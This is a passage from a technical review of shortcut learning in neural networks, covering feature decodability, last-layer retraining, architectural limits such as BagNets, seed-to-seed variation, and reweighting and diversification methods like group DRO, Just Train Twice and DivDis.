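Hermann and Lampinen compared trained networks with untrained ones, a baseline missing from the Colored MNIST results. A network with random weights preserves much of the information in an image. In one set of images, each showed a single object whose shape, texture and colour were each drawn from seven options. A linear decoder could read the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Shape was harder to decode and texture hardest, though both were above chance. In another set, each image showed a large letter made of small ones. The decoder identified both the large and the small letter with over 60% accuracy, when guessing would give about 4%.

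They then trained networks on data in which two of these features both predicted the label perfectly. With colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training, but shape was less decodable than before training in two of AlexNet's upper layers and in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. With shape and texture, texture was less decodable than before training in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training removed information about a feature that predicted the label on every example. In both pairs, the networks kept the feature that had been easier to decode before training.

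Another experiment used lists of 32 bits. Half of the bits contained an easy feature, which a linear layer can compute, and the other half contained an XOR. The XOR matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature matched it. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, a five-layer network relied on it more than on the XOR. Since the two features are independent given the label, the most accurate classifier would follow the XOR whenever they disagree.

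The XOR could be decoded reliably only from networks that used it. A nonlinear decoder with 2,048 examples did little better than a linear one, so nonlinear encoding does not explain the failure to decode it from the other networks. Single input bits could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy, since a network can lose most of a feature while keeping traces of its parts. If a decoder gets each of two bits right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets their XOR right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

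Kirichenko and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the core feature is decodable if the correlation is below 100% or the difference in complexity is not too large. The XOR result is an exception, since the easy feature that displaced the XOR predicted the label correctly only 80% of the time. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that a spurious feature can suppress the learning of XOR is consistent with this exception. Hermann and Lampinen trained on only 256 examples, which may have made the XOR unusually hard to learn. Their core feature was also an imperfect predictor of the label, unlike the core feature in Dominoes, which is always right.

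### A noisy core feature

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that such imperfections decide whether last-layer retraining works. They analyse a linear network with one hidden layer that has fewer units than inputs. The core feature c predicts the target with an error of variance η_core², and the spurious feature s equals the target plus an error of variance η_spu². Training then gives the core feature a share of the total weight equal to

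α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

A network uses the core feature less when that feature is noisier. In a network with a single hidden unit, that unit computes αc + (1 − α)s after training, where c is the core feature and s is the spurious one. Retraining the last layer can only rescale this sum, so it cannot remove s, even on data where s no longer correlates with the label and is only noise.

Suppose c has a variance of 1, η_core is 0.1 and η_spu is 0.3. Then α is 0.9, and the squared error after retraining is about 1.1 times the minimum possible. Swapping the two noise levels lowers α to 0.1 and raises the error to about six times the minimum. For wider hidden layers, Ye and colleagues prove that after long training the error is at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the minimum if the core feature is the less noisy one, but stays well above the minimum if it is the noisier one.

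In the second case, the spurious feature predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does, so minimizing the loss produces hidden units that mostly represent the spurious one.

To test this on images, Ye and colleagues flipped some of the labels and compared networks pretrained on ImageNet before and after further training on the benchmark, retraining the last layer each time. On Dominoes, further training raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, and lowered it by up to 12 points when the core feature was noisier. On Waterbirds, where the background is wrong 5% of the time, further training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when no labels were flipped. It lowered worst-group accuracy once 6% of the labels were flipped, and the drop reached 5.5 points at 10%.

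The flipped labels were also in the set used for retraining, but they don't explain the loss. A classifier fitted to the original ImageNet features scored about 93% with or without the flipped labels, while one fitted to the features trained on Waterbirds fell from 95.0% without them to 87.6% with them. These scores are higher than usual because the researchers grouped images by background only. CelebA fits the theory less well, because training still helped slightly when 10% of the labels were wrong, although the spurious feature was wrong only 6% of the time.

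The paper is named after its remedy, which is to freeze a share of the pretrained features, chosen without using labels, and train the rest. With a quarter of the features frozen, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.4% at 10% label noise.

### Skin lesions

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applies the method to telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in medical photographs. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images to get a balanced set for retraining and testing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

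| | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. After retraining, accuracy was lowest on benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%.

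It is also doubtful how much of the original problem the patch caused. The ordinary network missed about 35% of malignant lesions with or without a patch. Malignant lesions make up only 12% of the training images, and retraining on equal numbers of malignant and benign images would make the classifier more likely to predict "malignant". That alone could raise accuracy on both malignant groups and lower it on both benign ones.

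After retraining, the classifier was more accurate on images with a patch in both classes. If it still treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, it would have done worse on malignant lesions with patches. One possible reason is that the patches on malignant lesions were pasted and those on benign lesions were real. The new layer may have learned to tell them apart, in which case balancing the set introduced a new shortcut.

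Le and colleagues also examined single hidden units with activation maps, which show the parts of an image that a unit responds to. Some units responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch, and retraining gave the patch-only units a weight of zero. A third group responded to the patch when one was present and to the lesion otherwise. Retraining kept some of these units, and no weight on such a unit can preserve its response to the lesion while removing its response to the patch. The evidence is a few example images, and the researchers acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that networks only partly separate spurious features from others, and that the degree of separation depends on the architecture.

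### How much of the error the last layer explains

If a network's earlier layers are as good as they would have been without the shortcut, retraining the last layer should remove all the extra errors the shortcut causes. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how close retraining comes to doing this. They trained networks on a clean and a skewed version of each dataset. In the clean version the spurious feature carried no information, and in the skewed version 127 of every 128 images were made to fit the shortcut. They then trained hybrids, in which the last layer learned from one version and all the earlier layers from the other. The layers trained at the same time, so each could adapt to the rest.

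When networks pretrained on ImageNet were then trained on skewed data, giving them a last layer trained on clean images removed 67% to 88% of the extra error, depending on the dataset and architecture. Most of the remainder came from the block of layers just before the last one. For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the average error was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. A clean last layer removes 67% of the difference. That leaves an error of about 7.4%, more than three times that of the clean network, so the skewed data had damaged the features too.

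The opposite hybrid, with clean features and a last layer trained on skewed images, made almost no extra errors on Waterbirds. On CelebA, up to 17.5% of the extra error remained. So we can't say the shortcut is in the last layer, because changing the earlier layers removes at least as much of it. A likely reason is that clean training makes the background harder to read from the last hidden layer, as Hermann and Lampinen found for features unrelated to the label. Spurious information can also enter in early layers. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests audio classifiers on unfamiliar background sounds, which lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points even when the classifier used only the activity of one network's first layer.

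The last layer explains less of the preference for texture over shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on stylized images, in which texture is uninformative. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained entirely on stylized images had a shape bias of 81.4%.

### What makes the features better

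Izmailov and colleagues used last-layer retraining to compare the features learned by ordinary training with those learned by group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimize the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ordinary training and 90.6% for group DRO. After they retrained each network's last layer on balanced data, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no special training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining. Group DRO thus seems to improve how a network weights its features much more than it improves the features themselves.

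Architecture and pretraining made a much larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on the satellite images and X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, models with higher average accuracy before last-layer retraining also had higher worst-group accuracy after it. A penalty on large weights often helped before retraining but seldom after, so its main effect was again on the last layer. Blanking out a random rectangle of each training image, a common augmentation, made the bird features in Waterbirds worse. The researchers suspect that the rectangle is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background.

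### Strongly encoded, weakly encoded

The feature that dominates a network's internal activity may not be the one the network relies on. To show this, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two unrelated features through separate outputs, so that both mattered equally for the task. One feature was the value of a single input bit, and the other was the parity of four other bits. The networks learned both perfectly.

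The researchers measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The single bit explained far more than the parity. A plot of the two main directions of variation, a standard way to inspect a network, showed two clusters for the single bit and hardly any trace of the parity. The gap narrowed but did not close when the researchers trained the network on the parity first.

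The network still fully used the weakly encoded feature. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the hidden activity along the direction for parity, the network's parity output flipped and its single-bit output stayed the same. Flipping the parity output took a much smaller shift than flipping the single-bit output.

The bias can favour the harder feature. When trained to report an object's colour, shape and texture, both plain convolutional networks and ResNets learned shape most slowly. In the final pooling layer, colour dominated in the plain networks, but shape dominated in the ResNets. In a different task, with three objects and only two possible answers per question, ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape.

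A new last layer needs large weights to use a weakly encoded feature, but the penalty in logistic regression discourages large weights. The layer also has to find the right direction from a small balanced set. A low decoding score may therefore mean that the feature is weakly encoded rather than absent. A high score does not show that the network uses the feature, as the fully correlated Dominoes with two digits illustrate.

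## When the intended feature could not have been selected

A classifier may label ducks by their background because it could not have learned to use the bird's appearance instead. The photographs might not show enough of the bird, the architecture might be unable to compute a rule based on the bird, or training might be unable to find weights that compute it. Changing the learner's inductive bias would then help little or not at all.

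### Shortcuts that predict better

D'Amour and colleagues give the skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink as an example of a structural failure. Doctors can feel a lesion or ask how fast it has grown. If that knowledge influenced which lesions they marked, no classifier could recover all the information in the ink from the skin's appearance alone, even with more photographs of the same kind.

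The marks might also be redundant. If the doctors relied only on what the photograph shows, a network could in principle reach the same judgement from the skin, and the ink would be the easier of two features. D'Amour and colleagues write only that the doctors may have used other information, so the example illustrates structural failure but doesn't prove that this classifier was a case of it. One could check by training a classifier on unmarked photographs and comparing its held-out accuracy with the original classifier's accuracy on marked ones. Equal accuracy would suggest that the ink was unnecessary.

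Another check is to impose the intended behaviour and see whether held-out performance falls. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, did this with models that predicted ten-year survival from the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Clinicians expect that, all else being equal, the predicted chance of survival never rises with cancer stage, but a neural network and a model made of many decision trees both broke this rule. The researchers asked clinicians which features should push the prediction in only one direction, then retrained the tree model with those directions as constraints. Performance did not fall, so a function with the expected behaviour was among those consistent with the data, and the original fault was not structural. The constraint is fairly weak, though, since it fixes the direction of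 a feature's effect but not how much the model relies on it.

D'Amour and colleagues argue that many perception problems have no structural conflict, because the relevant part of the input is enough to recover the label with high certainty. This argument is reasonable for a sharp photograph of a duck, but it is less reasonable for a blurred one.

### Networks that cannot use arrangement

Architecture can rule out a feature completely. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified a ResNet-50 so that none of its units receives input from a region more than 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, in images 224 pixels wide. The resulting network, a BagNet, computes the evidence for each class from every small patch separately and then takes the average:

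score_k(x) = (1/P) Σ_p g_k(x_p)

Here x_p is the p-th of P patches, and g_k(x_p) is the evidence for class k in that patch. An average does not depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a drawing shows two eyes, a nose and a mouth on a blank page, all spaced more than a patch width apart. If we move the mouth above the eyes, the drawing contains the same patches in different places, so the score stays the same (apart from small effects of where the patch edges fall). Training can change only g, and no choice of g distinguishes the two drawings, so a rule that depends on how the parts of the face are arranged is outside the function class F.

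BagNets still do well on ImageNet. With 33-pixel patches, the right label was among the five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of the images, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Some of the evidence they use is plainly a shortcut. BagNets often identified the tench, a fish that anglers hold up for the camera, by fingers in front of a greenish background.

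Training on ImageNet therefore does little to make a network learn how parts fit together. An ordinary network that ignores arrangement may be unable to use it or may not need it. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, can combine information from the whole picture. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images in a way that roughly preserves their local features, its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also blanked out patches of images, separately and together, and found that parts more than about 30 pixels apart had nearly independent effects on VGG-16's output. Distant parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

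### Global shape in ordinary networks

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that ordinary convolutional networks make limited use of global shape. The researchers took six black silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly and rearranged the parts of each. The right label stayed among the network's top five for five of the six, while people who saw the scrambled silhouettes for a second named only 23% of them. The researchers then kept the overall shapes but gave them jagged edges. People named 92% of these, but the right label was never in the network's top five.

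Six silhouettes is a small sample. The jagged edges were also misleading, since the network often output curly-haired dog breeds. Strong evidence for the wrong class can outweigh shape information that the network encodes. Scrambling also had some effect. On average, the probability the network assigned to the right label was 2.26 times as high before scrambling as after.

Baker and colleagues tested whether trained networks use global shape. They treated whether networks could learn to use it as a separate question, which their experiments did not address. But they suspected that convolutional networks would fail even with training designed to teach them global shape.

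In a study York University announced in 2022, Baker and James Elder again found that deep networks lack the human sensitivity to configuration. This time they used altered images they called Frankensteins, which Doshi and colleagues describe as silhouettes with the bottom half flipped. Doshi and colleagues object that flipping does not change a symmetric shape.

On Doshi and colleagues' test, which uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 pieces, the three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, little better than chance. The averaging formula alone does not force this result, because by our calculation about three quarters of the 33-pixel patches cross a seam between two pieces and therefore differ between the pictures. These differences evidently gave the networks too little information to recognize the objects.

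Some current models do not have this limit, since the best vision transformers come close to human scores. Doshi and colleagues also showed how one transformer, DINOv2, uses arrangement. Its score dropped sharply from the normal 61% when they let each patch in a single middle layer exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they blocked those nearby patches instead.

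*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that both convolutional networks and transformers fail the test after ordinary training on labels. The top models are all transformers, but they also differ from the convolutional networks in their training objectives and data, so the comparison doesn't show how well a convolutional network would do with the same training.

### Expressible but out of reach

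Universal approximation theorems do not settle all such doubts. The classic version guarantees that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as we like, provided the layer has enough units.

The proviso matters because a real network has a fixed size. Giving every possible input its own hidden unit can express any rule, but for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels this would take up to 2^784 units, or about 10^236. The theorem also applies only to networks whose units can combine information from the whole input. Widening a BagNet does not give its units this ability.

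The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent will find suitable weights, even when they exist, or how many examples it would need. Parity functions and the XOR model of gradient starvation are proven cases where a small network can express the target but a given training procedure fails to learn it. The theorem also applies to both the background rule and the bird rule, so it doesn't explain which one a network learns.

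Without such proofs, it is hard to show that a network can express a function but training cannot find it. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) took AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on relations that people learn from a few examples. One task was to decide whether two irregular shapes were the same or different. Retraining only AlexNet's last layer gave 54.4% accuracy, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another task was to decide whether a dot lay inside or outside a closed figure surrounded by stray lines. Retraining only the last layer gave chance accuracy. Retraining all the layers gave 74%, which fell to about 66% on new kinds of figure.

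The researchers accept that convolutional networks can in theory capture an enormous number of relations, and they attribute the failures to the networks lacking computations for abstract relations. But a training set that was too small or a training run that was too short might also produce 74% accuracy. Nobody has shown that some setting of AlexNet's weights solves the task, so the network may be unable to represent a solution, or it may be able to represent one but fail to learn it.

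Their third task had a different outcome. Each image showed two polygons, one with a red dot inside, and the network had to report whether the dotted polygon had more sides. With all layers trainable, the networks learned this for polygons with three to five sides but performed at chance on polygons with six to ten. Baker and colleagues count this as another failure to learn a relation. The result is also consistent with underspecification, because the training data did not distinguish the intended rule from one that works without counting sides. A network could answer every training image correctly by recognizing triangles, quadrilaterals and pentagons and learning an order for those three shapes.

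### Training without the shortcut

The most direct test of whether a network could have used a feature is to train the same architecture on data without the shortcut, such as images of birds with random backgrounds. The conclusion depends on the network's accuracy on both the training images and new images of the same kind.

| Training images | New images | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | High accuracy | The network can express the feature and learn it from this many examples |
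| High accuracy | Low accuracy | The network memorized the images, and may need more of them |
| Low accuracy | Low accuracy | The images lack the information, the network cannot express the rule, or training cannot find it |

If people can do the task from the same images, the images contain the necessary information. Researchers can then test whether a network can learn the intended feature by trying a larger network, a longer training run or different starting weights. One success shows that the architecture used can learn it, while repeated failures only make it more likely that the architecture can't.

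High accuracy on new images rules out misspecification, provided the researchers have not left another shortcut in the data. It does not show that the network would learn the feature with the shortcut present, since gradient starvation can prevent that. It also does not rule out a structural conflict. To check for one, we need to test the new network on held-out data from the original source, where the shortcut still works. If it does as well there as the ordinary network, the intended function was data-consistent and the original problem was underspecified. If it does worse, the shortcut may add information, but training on altered images may also have lowered its accuracy, as it probably did for the ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures.

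Baker and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in 2018, with training images in which texture and local shape do not indicate the class. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, ran one with patterns of four handwritten letters. In one version of the task, the classes all contained the same letters and differed only in how the letters were arranged. The researchers trained networks on up to 20 such classes. They then showed each network a rotated or resized pattern from a class it had not been trained on and had it pick the matching pattern out of four.

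With only four training classes the networks did rather poorly, but accuracy rose quickly as the number of classes grew, even though the total number of training images stayed the same. Accuracy was just as high when the patterns used letters the networks had never trained on, so they had not simply memorized what particular groups of letters look like. This is strong evidence that convolutional networks can learn arrangement. However, four separate letters on an empty background are much easier to parse than the outline of a bear.

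Jang and colleagues also trained networks on classes that differed in both letters and arrangement. When tested on each cue separately, the networks did much better with arrangement. The preference for local detail in ImageNet classifiers is therefore not a fixed property of these architectures. The researchers suggest that arrangement is the more useful cue when patterns rotate and change size.

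They found similar results with images of faces, and other work is consistent with this. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two networks trained to recognize faces, an Inception network and a ResNet, detected changes in the layout of a face as well as changes in its features. Faces all have the same parts, so layout is more useful to a network that has to tell people apart than to one that has to tell a violin from a camel.

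### What different seeds reveal

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same model many times on the same data with different random seeds, which set things such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then checked that the trained models did equally well on held-out data and compared them on stress tests, which are test sets designed to reveal a particular weakness.

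For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger convolutional network pretrained on about 300 million images. The stress tests included corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

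| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50s varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of which copies would do well on the corrupted ones.

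Some of the variation between copies is noise from the finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measures this noise by fine-tuning language models 1,000 times each. For the smaller version of BERT, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 points, but it would be only an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited test set. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. This noise can't explain the result for pixelated images, because with 50,000 test images it would account for only about 0.2 of the 2.4 points.

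Chance is a more serious concern for the medical results. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies' performance varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied in accuracy on particular skin types, but the evidence of a real difference was moderate for one type (p = 0.03) and weaker for the others, and the researchers call these results exploratory.

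In the language experiments, models varied in how strongly they relied on one shortcut, the association between professions and gender. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models' ratings correlated closely with human ratings, at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then took sentences about people in different professions, such as a nurse, and measured how much closer a model rated each one to the same sentence about a woman than to the same sentence about a man. Depending on the model, the correlation between this gap and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate models had only slightly stronger gender associations, so a model can rate sentences well without a strong gender association.

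The 100 copies of BERT whose accuracy on subject–object swaps ranged from 0% to 66% are an even clearer case. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on these copies, which found that those that use syntax and those that mostly ignore word order lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

### Variation and agreement

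Systematic differences between copies of a network that perform equally well on held-out data show underspecification, but they do not show that the intended function is consistent with the data. A ResNet-50 three standard deviations above the mean would still classify only about 27% of the pixelated images correctly, so these experiments include no network that both fits ImageNet and handles pixelation well. The gender correlation was also around 0.3 even in the models where it was weakest. Changing the seed may change how much a network relies on a shortcut without eliminating that reliance in any copy.

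Agreement between copies is harder to interpret, because it doesn't imply a structural conflict. One of D'Amour and colleagues' own examples shows why. They simulated an epidemic with a standard model and fitted the same model to the early case numbers. Misspecification is impossible here, because the data came from the model. Its two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate

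β − 1/D

and the data reveal only this difference. With β = 0.5 per day and D = 10 days, the rate is 0.4. With β = 0.6 and D = 5, it is also 0.4. Yet by the model's equations, 48% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure. If all runs started from the same value, they would produce the same forecast, even though the data allow others.

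Any one of the four features in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments was enough to predict the label, so there was no structural conflict, yet their networks preferred colour run after run. The runs agreed because they shared an architecture, a loss function and an optimizer, none of which changes with the seed.

Ordinary training choices may also increase agreement between seeds. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks on each of several financial datasets, changing only the starting weights. They left out weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, because either might reduce the variation they were studying. If they are right, a developer who uses these methods could see more agreement even though the data are just as ambiguous.

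D'Amour and colleagues describe their procedure as a conservative indicator, since a few seeds explore only a small part of F*. To tell a structural conflict from a strong bias, researchers have to vary more than the seed. They can change the architecture or the optimizer and see whether the shortcut persists, or impose the intended behaviour and measure any resulting drop in performance on held-out data.

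## Interventions that change which feature is selected

If a network relies on the background after ordinary training but on the bird after training with a different objective, its architecture cannot have prevented it from using the bird. Attempts to fix shortcuts therefore also test what causes them, as long as we account for the extra information each fix supplies.

### Giving rare groups more weight

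Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the objective on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and n_g for the number of training examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a number q_g for each group, with all of them adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

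1. Draw an example from one of the groups and compute its loss.
2. Multiply that group's q_g by e^(η_q × loss), where η_q is a small step size, then rescale all the q's so that they again add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by q_g.

If one group's loss stays at 2, another's stays at 0.1, and η_q is 0.01, the harder group has about 6.7 times the weight of the easier one after 100 draws from each.

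With standard training settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training, but both reached 41.1% on CelebA. A network that has memorized every training image has almost no loss in any group, so it minimizes both the average loss and the worst-group loss. Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger on Waterbirds and 1,000 times stronger on CelebA, which kept the networks from fitting every training image. Worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA with ordinary training, but rose to 84.6% and 86.7% with group DRO.

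The model still generalized worse on small groups. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell 15.4 points from training to test images for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Adding a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group, raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%. The term is about eight times as large for the smallest group (56 images) as for the largest (3,498).

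A simpler method samples every group equally often. After tuning, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, a little below group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI it scored 64.8%, below ordinary training (66.4%) and far below group DRO (77.7%). Its fixed weights apparently overemphasized the rarest group there, whereas group DRO shifts weight to other groups once a group's loss falls.

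Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. Sagawa and colleagues found that, after subsampling, larger models had better average and worst-group accuracy than smaller ones. On CelebA, a large network's average accuracy was 88.9% after subsampling, about six points lower than with ordinary training. The network learned hair colour from a small fraction of the data, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain why ordinary training failed to learn it.

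Group DRO, equal sampling and subsampling all require someone to record the spurious feature for every training example, but none of them adds new examples. Their success means that the original data already contained enough information to learn a rule that works on every group. Nothing in the data indicated that the rare groups should count for more than their share of the examples. If, for example, the background matches the label in every training image, the minority groups are empty and reweighting cannot help.

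### Finding the exceptions without group labels

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the shortcut itself to find the exceptions:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop before it memorizes the training set.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train another network on a dataset that contains each of these examples many times and every other example once.

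The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. All three methods were tuned on a validation set with group labels.

| | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land (87.5%), and these made up 19.1% of its error set of about 257 images. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the particular images matter much less than the proportions of the groups. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered it by six points. Part of the improvement therefore comes from giving more weight to waterbirds, the rarer class, whatever their background.

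The method works only if the network learns the shortcut first. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and lower when it trained for much less or much more. If a network learned both features at the same time, as Qiu and colleagues observed with staircase functions, its early errors would not single out the minority groups.

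Selecting the examples with the largest errors helps on some datasets and hurts on others. Fazla and Hashemi trained networks on the tenth of the data with the largest errors early in training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 62.2% for a random tenth. But it was 35.2% compared with 66.0% on MetaShift, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts, and 28.5% compared with 51.1% on a version of UrbanCars. Many of the hard examples in those two datasets may be hard for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. A set consisting mostly of exceptions to the shortcut might also teach the network the opposite correlation.

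Just Train Twice still needs group labels for choosing the stopping point and the number of copies. When Liu and colleagues chose these without group labels, using average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. A few labels can be enough, since the method still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, but with half as many it reached only 76.0%.

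### Models that must disagree

Researchers can also look for the core feature when the training data contain no exceptions, by training several models that all fit the data and penalizing them for being alike. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, minimize

Σ_i R(f_i) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σ_k ∇f_i(x_k) · ∇f_j(x_k)

R(f_i) is the training loss of model i. The gradient ∇f_i(x_k) lists how much the model's score for example k changes when each input value changes slightly. If one model responds only to pixels of the bird and another only to pixels of the background, the product of their gradients is zero, and so is the penalty.

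One test of the penalty used collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In every training image, any one of the tiles is enough to predict the label. Without the penalty, 32 models with different starting weights all used only the digit.

However, models can satisfy the penalty by relying on different single pixels. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues added another penalty that discourages a model from responding to changes that do not occur in real images. They used unlabelled collages, including ones in which the four tiles varied independently, to estimate which changes occur. The table gives the best model's accuracy (%) for each tile, on a test set where only that tile indicates the label.

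| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8 | 50.0 | about 50 | 50.0 |
| 128 models, gradient penalty only | 98.7 | 84.9 | 71.6 | 61.5 |
| 8 models, both penalties, then fine-tuning | 99.7 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 |
| Training with only that tile informative | 99.9 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 |

With eight models, the accuracy for each tile comes close to what the same small network achieves when only that tile is informative. The network could therefore express and learn all four rules, even from data in which the digit was always available.

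Someone must still decide which model to use, and held-out accuracy cannot separate models that agree on all data like the training data. In the collages, it would be misleading if people wanted a model that used the vehicle, because a model that used only the vehicle would score about 68% on new collages from the same source, while one that used only the digit would score nearly 100%. The figures in the table assume that someone picks the best model for each tile using labelled test images.

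The same problem arises with Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of tissue in which the classifier must detect tumours in images from hospitals not in the training data. Teney and colleagues trained 12 linear classifiers on frozen features from an existing network. The best was 82.5% accurate on the test hospitals, compared with 68.4% after ordinary training. Accuracy on images from the training hospitals did not predict which classifier would do well at other hospitals, and the best classifier for one set of new hospitals was typically not the best for another. Labels for 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, would have been enough to choose well.

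Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, build the choice into their method, DivDis. They train one network with several output layers, called heads, and use unlabelled images from the setting where people will use the classifier. The objective is

Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i; f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i D(f_i)

L(f_i) is the loss of head i on the labelled training data. I(f_i; f_j) is the mutual information between the predictions of heads i and j on the unlabelled images, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. D(f_i) penalizes head i for giving nearly all of those images the same label.

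Suppose the unlabelled images show waterbirds and landbirds equally often, each half the time on water and half on land. The predictions of a head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background then have zero mutual information, while those of two heads that both use the background have one bit. Two heads that always give opposite answers also have one bit, which is why Lee and colleagues penalize mutual information instead of agreement. If bird and background matched in all the unlabelled images too, any two accurate heads would agree on them despite the penalty. The unlabelled images therefore show that bird and background can occur separately, but not which of them people care about.

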